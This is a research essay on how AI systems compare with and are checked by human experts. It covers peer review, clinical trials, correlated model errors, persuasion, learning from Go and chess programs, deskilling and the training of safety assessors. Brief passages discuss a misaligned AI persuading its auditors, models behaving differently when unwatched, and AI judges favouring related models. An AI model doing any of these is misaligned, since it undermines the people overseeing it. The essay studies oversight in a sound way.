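In peer review, AI now does well against individual experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had.

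The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. They lost track of long papers and didn't always know the conventions of a subfield. The researchers conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, which is reasonable, but they compared reviewers working separately, so their results don't show whether a person improves an AI's review by editing it. Scientists may not insist on testing this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on AAAI-26, a large AI conference that supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In the 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

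Forecasting shows how people's knowledge can help even when no person makes the final judgment. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), combining the AI system's forecasts with the market's gave more accurate forecasts than the market alone. Berger and colleagues say it is well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments produces such gains. The losses in the experiments may therefore come less from what people know than from how they decide when to use it. Who the people are may also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) makes that claim in its title, though its experiment had only 14 teams with AI.

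### The same expert with a better machine

As AI improves, an expert can go from helping to hindering without getting any worse. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. An expert notices half of these mistakes and corrects 80% of the ones she notices, so she corrects 80. She improves the result as long as she changes fewer than 80 of the AI's 800 right answers, or 10%, to wrong ones. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate AIs.

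| AI's mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes the expert corrects | Right answers she can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

An expert who changes 2% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones is very useful in the first row and barely useful in the second. In the third, she corrects 4 mistakes and introduces about 20. Even this assumes that she still notices half of the AI's mistakes, and the few that remain as the AI improves are probably the hardest to notice.

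The dermatologists corrected 34% of the AI's mistakes, not far below the 40% in this example. To improve on the AI, they had to give wrong answers in fewer than 4.8% of the cases it got right, but they did so in 10.4%, or 67 cases. In 61 of these, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and didn't accept the AI's right one. Most of the loss in this trial therefore came from deferring to the AI too little, although people often worry that experts will defer too much.

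So far, every mistake has counted the same, but approving a dangerous system can be far worse than delaying a safe one. Suppose all ten of the AI's mistakes in the last row are dangerous systems that it approved, and each would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay. Stopping four of them would prevent as much harm as 400 needless delays would cause. The expert therefore does more good than harm unless she wrongly holds up over 40% of the cases that the AI judged correctly.

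This works only if she can stop systems but can't release ones that the AI would stop. Otherwise, some of her mistakes would be the more serious kind. The example also depends on the factor of 100, which is a value judgment that citizens may want to make for themselves.

### Choosing a second checker

A human expert can help identify which of the AI's judgments to recheck, even if she shouldn't make the final decision. She doesn't need to be as accurate as the AI to do this, but she does need to make different mistakes.

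Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and a second AI with the same error rate checks it. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. But two AIs often fail on the same questions. Error correlation measures this overlap, with 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for mistakes on exactly the same questions. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6% of questions (0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95).

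If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a person is independently wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong in only 1% of cases (0.05 × 0.2). But they disagree in 23% of cases, and someone has to settle every disagreement.

| Per 1,000 cases | Second AI | Independent person |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes both make, which nobody notices | 26 | 10 |
| Disagreements to settle | 48 | 230 |
| Disagreements in which the first AI was right | 24 | 190 |
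| Final mistakes if every disagreement is settled correctly | 26 | 10 |
| Final mistakes if 90% are settled correctly | 31 | 33 |

The person exposes 40 of the first AI's 50 mistakes, while the second AI exposes 24. But settling every disagreement in the person's favor would leave 200 mistakes, and settling every one in the first AI's favor would still leave 50. The check is useful only if there is another way to find out who is right, such as a further test or more evidence. The person is a better checker than the second AI only if that method is right more than about 91% of the time and is practical to use nearly five times as often as with the second AI.

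### How often AI systems share mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but AI systems do share a lot of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When more accurate models were both wrong, they agreed even more often, including when they came from different companies. If this continues, AI systems could become worse checks on one another as they improve.

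Having models vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting couldn't show which model to believe.

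In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. His method probably accounts for part of the 0.77. If two forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of 70 percentage points, though neither has necessarily made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, so the true difference may be smaller.

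Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI peer reviewers overlapped by 21%, while those from two human reviewers overlapped by only 3%. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new points than a second human reviewer does.

There is also evidence that several AIs can be much better than one at finding errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. This is consistent with the results on voting because the tasks are different. A system with the right answer can be outvoted, but when several systems search for errors, only one has to notice an error for someone to check it.

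Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much work it would take to check everything the systems flagged. In all seven errors that none of them found, he had removed information from a paper. This is worrying for safety reports, since a company is more likely to leave out an awkward result than to state a false one.

Shared mistakes also distort the results when one AI grades another's work, because the judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that is wrong about a question marks the right answer as wrong.

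They relate this to earlier research on AI systems favouring their own output. But it can also happen without favouritism, because related models have the same blind spots. If the same company built both systems in the opening example, the older one may have both problems. It could miss a danger that neither can detect, and flag something harmless that only the newer one can interpret.

### How independent people are

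The argument for a human checker assumes that the human's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The dermatology trial allows a rough test of this, because the doctors answered each question before they saw the AI's answer. They were wrong in 27% of the decisions where the AI was right and in 48% of those where it was wrong. The correlation between their errors and the AI's is about 0.15, perhaps because some questions are hard for both.

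Even this modest correlation removes most of a human checker's advantage over a second AI. In the earlier example, the number of mistakes she shares with the first AI would rise from 10 to 23 in 1,000, while the second AI shares 26. Her advantage would disappear at a correlation of 0.19.

After the doctors saw the AI's answers, they were wrong in 66% of the decisions the AI got wrong and in 10% of those it got right. The correlation between their errors and the AI's had risen to about 0.49, roughly what the example assumes for a second AI. Seeing the answers made the doctors more accurate but much less useful as an independent check.

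The AI's sources may have made doctors more likely to accept its wrong answers. In 48 decisions, a doctor began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought that at least one source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this.

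These effects may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received an AI's assessment, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against the doctors having copied the assessments wholesale. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment, because the analysis looked for differences in the notes as a whole.

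People can also share an AI's mistakes without consulting it. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, although his sample was too small to rule this out. But even before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to go wrong on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. With so few topics this is weak evidence, but it would make sense if the models had learned these biases from what people wrote.

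An AI can also be too easily influenced. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to hide each party's answer from the other until both have answered. This may not reduce doctors' overall performance much, since those who answered before consulting the AI scored only three points lower overall than those who consulted it first, a difference that could be chance. But they did clearly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

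Independence may be most at risk when the AI argues for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in text conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after about eight hours of coaching built around that AI. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did.

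AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

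In these experiments, experts tried to persuade members of the public, so the results don't show that AI can talk a safety specialist out of a correct judgment. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about an issue. But Hackenburg and colleagues include AI auditors among the people a system with the wrong aims might try to influence. A panel could protect itself a little by limiting the length of the AI's report and having someone check its claims before the members read it. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help a panel that has to vote the same week.

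### Overruling, sampling and proving

Letting a person overrule the AI makes sense where people still judge better, as METR's researchers apparently do with designs for new evaluations. It can also make sense if the person has evidence the AI lacks, as a doctor who has examined the patient might, or gets feedback quickly enough to learn when the AI is wrong. An organisation should keep testing how the AI performs without its experts, because otherwise it won't notice when they have started to make the results worse. Where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, it can let experts overrule the AI in the cautious direction for longer.

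When an AI handles thousands of similar cases better than people do, experts can do more good by auditing a random sample. They should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, then investigate disagreements to find faults in the system. The experts' mistakes then waste some time but don't affect the verdicts. If the sample reveals a recurring mistake by the AI, correcting the system helps with every later case.

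Vaccaro and colleagues used this approach on the AI agents behind their 2026 review. They checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an AI from a different model family check a larger sample. They rightly call their own checks a sanity check. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 30 papers would only have ruled out an error rate above about 10%, or above about 20% if they noticed only half of the mistakes. Any sample small enough for people to check would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million cases.

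Formal checks suit claims that someone can state exactly, such as those in a mathematical proof or a report's calculations. They avoid both kinds of human error described here, being persuaded of a wrong answer and stubbornly overriding a right one. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim they care about. A fixed list of what a safety report must contain would work similarly and would help catch omissions, like the seven that no system found in Litvak's test. But no one can currently state "this system is safe to release" exactly enough to prove it.

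All three methods are therefore hard to apply to a release verdict. There are too few releases to sample, the feedback comes late, and the most important part can't be proved. Panel members could write down their own verdicts before reading the older system's report. If they disagreed with it, they could delay the release until somebody had tested the disputed point further. On grounds of accuracy alone, there would be little reason to let them release a system that the older one had advised against releasing.

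## Whether people keep learning from machines that surpass them

Writing down a verdict before reading the older system's report is useful only if the panel's members can still reach a sensible one. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether people will keep that ability, and there is evidence for both predictions. One side expects people to absorb what better machines discover, so that human understanding can keep growing and somebody will be able to question the machine. The other expects people to stop practising because the machine does the work, so that today's experts lose their skill and nobody trains the next ones.

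### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go has the best record of how people respond to a machine that beats them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs had appeared by 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, another superhuman program, picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% scored 97.

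The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first move in a game to depart from every previously played sequence was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse, because these new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60.

Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from the line the program recommended, which is hard to prepare for by memorising moves.

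Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Still, something else is very unlikely to have ended 66 years of flat performance at that moment, and other researchers have found the same improvement. A bigger limitation for the present question is that the data end in 2021. Most of those professionals must have learned the game before AlphaGo, so the study shows what AI did for people who were already experts.

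Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess experts AlphaZero's ideas directly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another program could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that showed these patterns clearly.

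Four grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four scored higher the second time, rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Nobody attempted the second set without the lesson, so it may just have been easier. An answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their comments before choosing a more familiar one.

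The researchers failed to teach one idea, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first round missed it in the last. Because the researchers had already discarded every idea that another program couldn't learn, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. It does show that the best players can absorb some of it, after other people have done a lot of work to extract it.

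### Whether a machine's discovery lasts

A discovery that four grandmasters have learned will still disappear if they don't pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,155 people recruited online. Each player made ten moves through a network in which every move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points, because they led to moves worth 400 points each. Most people avoid early losses, so they rarely find this strategy.

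The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one of them as a teacher, and copied that player's moves before trying for themselves.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In the other 15 populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher, and at least one person in each population learned the strategy. Nine of these populations still had it in the last generation, after people had passed it on to other people three times, and the other six had lost it. In each later generation of the 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of the players could also describe the strategy in writing. They seem to have understood more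 than the students in Lille, whose wheels got faster but whose predictions did not improve.

Assuming a population was equally likely to lose the strategy each time people passed it on, the chance of loss was about 16% per step. At that rate, fewer than one population in five would still have the strategy after ten steps. But these populations were tiny, and in Henrich's model larger groups are better at keeping difficult skills. In an earlier experiment that Brinkmann also worked on, published in 2022, the machine's solution faded as people passed it on. So the 2025 result shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but we shouldn't expect this to happen automatically.

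Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine can change how people solve problems only if people would rarely find its strategy themselves, can learn it, and can see that it is better. In their pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help and couldn't pass on those that required a long, exact sequence of moves. They cite AlphaFold as a machine whose discoveries people use without learning from them, since its predictions of protein structures have not yet given biologists new intuitions.

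They also ran a simulation in which learners picked their teachers at random instead of choosing the highest scorer, and the benefit of having had machines in the population disappeared. People who hope to learn about AI risk from AI often have no such scores to go by. The players also had an incentive to teach well that most experts lack, because part of their bonus depended on how well their learners did.

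### When the machine does the practice

Experiments on learning are less encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled studies, AI repeatedly improves people's work while they have it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or worse. In Shen and Tamkin's randomised study, for instance, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without AI.

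*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved one set of logic puzzles alone, a second with simulated AI help available on request, and a third alone. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse on the third set. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who asks. The researchers think the harm occurs when the help replaces a person's own reasoning. If so, how people use AI matters as well as how often they use it.

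Such damage can be hard to notice. In competitive programming, one person might use AI to practise more effectively while another has it solve the problems, and both can submit equally good solutions. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that does nothing to prevent the use of AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao compared their records with the lists of entrants to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns are consistent with the idea that people who have acquired the skill qualify for these competitions, while those who have only produced the output do not. The evidence is observational, but it supports Heidari and Mohseni's preference for testing what people can defend without AI.

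Most workplaces have no such test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that companies can record in great detail how people use AI at work, but these records mostly show people using skills they already have. Laboratory studies can measure whether people learn new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the economy. Skills could be eroding or improving without anyone having the data to show it.

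A field can also lose practice in some subjects while becoming more productive overall. Heidari and Mohseni cite research on AI in science that finds output rising while the range of topics narrows. If scientists who use AI concentrate on the same questions, fewer people will have experience with the neglected ones when a problem arises there. In Go, by contrast, players made more novel moves after AI arrived, possibly because a player who tries an unusual move learns within hours whether it works, while a scientist who chooses an unusual topic may wait years and have nothing to publish.

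Narrowing would be especially unfortunate for AI safety. The AI systems that researched sycophancy already relied almost entirely on one basic approach. If human researchers follow their lead and focus on whatever AI does well, both could neglect the same kinds of failure.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and in the three months after.

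The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had also nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were busier.

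A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

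| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

With the AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, and the experienced doctors did no better than before. After the AI was removed, neither group differed clearly from its original detection rate. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Of the 13 doctors, six finished with lower detection rates, five with higher and two with about the same.

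The trial included only 13 doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Even so, its results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, though a smaller one remains possible. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% after adjustment for other factors. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

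Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill might therefore dip while people rely on AI and recover once they stop. If so, that is reassuring for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a few months, but less so for a safety panel. The panel's members would be much closer to the position of the Polish doctors, because they would use AI for most of their work and set it aside only to write down their own verdicts.

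Other studies have found different results. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) found no decline in what doctors detected without AI, and those who had been good at it improved faster, though doctors might have improved over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair, and the Polish study doesn't prove that AI makes experts worse.

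### What Go has that safety assessment lacks

Go and chess are unusually good settings for learning from a machine because their rules don't change. An idea that a player picked up from a program in 2017 is still sound today. But the subject that AI safety assessors study changes with every new model, so a lesson about how one generation of AI systems hides its mistakes may be out of date before assessors can teach it to others.

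Players also find out quickly whether they have understood an idea. They can try it in dozens of practice games and use a program to see within seconds how much each move weakened their position. A doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, if ever. Safety assessors have the same problem, and one who wrongly delays a safe system may never learn that it was safe.

Professional players also have a motive to keep learning, because they have to compete without a machine's help and their careers depend on what they can do alone. So do programmers who want to qualify for a contest that bans AI. Most other professionals are paid for results and usually have good reasons to use AI to get them. An assessor with ten business days to examine a model will probably let AI do whatever it does fastest, even if doing it by hand would teach her more.

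Despite these differences, people could still learn about AI from AI. Some parts of assessment resemble Go quite closely. An assessor can look for errors in a set of test questions and compare her list with one that experts have confirmed. She can forecast events that will resolve within a few months. Practising on models with planted faults, as suggested earlier, would also give her an answer the same day. People could probably get better at these tasks by studying how an AI does them.

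People have much less chance of this with the hardest judgments, such as whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching. Even if an AI explains its answer clearly, a person who can't check the answer doesn't know whether she has learned something true. The grandmasters also had no reason to doubt AlphaZero's aims, and a bad suggestion would only have lost them a game.

Even in Go, where players improved by learning from the programs, the programs still play better. This kind of learning is enough for the argument from self-government if assessors only have to understand an AI's reasons well enough to question them, but it doesn't support the hope that people will go on making the most accurate judgments.

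### Where the next experts will come from

The professional Go players and the grandmasters had spent years building their skill before they began to study the machines, but newcomers may not get the chance to do the same. Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that experts are moving from doing tasks themselves to directing AI systems, checking their output and taking responsibility for it. These experts need to sense when something looks wrong, an ability people have traditionally developed by doing the simpler tasks that AI now does.

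Rousse and Scapini illustrate the change with Maya, an accountant whose employer gave her three months to build a revenue analysis system in software she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. She made progress when she started asking which steps to take instead of asking for the finished product. She also joined a group of people with similar problems, where a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how he had organised his data.

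Maya is a single case from one author's consulting work, but her story shows the difficulty. She could tell when ChatGPT had given her figures for the whole year instead of for particular days because she had 15 years of experience in restaurant accounting and correct accounts to compare them with. A 22-year-old in the same job would have had the same tutor but not the experience. Even an experienced person assessing a new kind of AI system might have no answers known to be correct to check it against.

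Fewer people may now be getting entry-level jobs. Rousse and Scapini cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior roles were shrinking where AI could do much of the work, mainly because firms hired fewer beginners. They also cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment fell most at entry level. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors put employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. Rousse and Scapini acknowledge that economists still disagree about the cause.

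This could matter even if every firm acts sensibly. In Enrique Ide's model, a firm that automates its entry-level work saves money now, but later fewer people will have learned from experts. Much of the cost falls on other firms that would have hired those people, so no single firm has enough reason to keep training them.

The delay also makes such a shortage easy to miss. Imagine a profession with 300 qualified assessors, in which training takes five years and a career lasts another 30. Each year ten people retire and ten new assessors qualify. If the number of people starting training halves today, the profession stays at 300 for five years, because those already in training continue to qualify. It then shrinks by five people a year, to 275 after ten years and eventually to 150. If somebody notices after ten years and restores the old number of trainees, the profession still shrinks to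 250 over the next five years, while the larger intake trains.

The profession has to choose how many people to train before anyone knows whether AI will take over. People who expect it to can reply that nobody will need 300 assessors by then, and they may be right. But training too few people would be harder to correct than training too many. A profession with too many trainees can stop recruiting next year, while one that has lost its teachers might have to rebuild from written records. Heidari and Mohseni cite Michael Polanyi's view that scientists hand down some skills that they can't fully write down.

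Rousse and Scapini propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship" rather than keeping beginners away from AI. A novice would learn to do some of the work by hand, compare AI's output with known examples, and hear from an experienced person why an answer is good or bad. Employers would reserve some real but limited assignments for novices and keep a library of cases in which AI had failed. Because AI can generate examples so easily, an apprentice might see far more cases than earlier generations did.

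This plan is sensible, but Rousse and Scapini report no trial of it. Its success probably depends on details that the learning experiments have only begun to examine, such as whether the novice tries a problem before seeing the AI's answer. A profession could regularly test its apprentices without AI, as the programming competitions do, and would know within a year or two whether they were learning to judge the AI or only to operate it.

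AI assessment already has some of the material for such an apprenticeship. The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath identified hundreds of questions that experts have confirmed are faulty. A trainee could look for the faults in a sample of these questions alone, then see what the AI flagged and what the reviewers decided. She would add nothing to the original audit and would take up some of an experienced reviewer's time. An organisation that pays only for verdicts would have no reason to employ her, so the money would have to come from a training budget.
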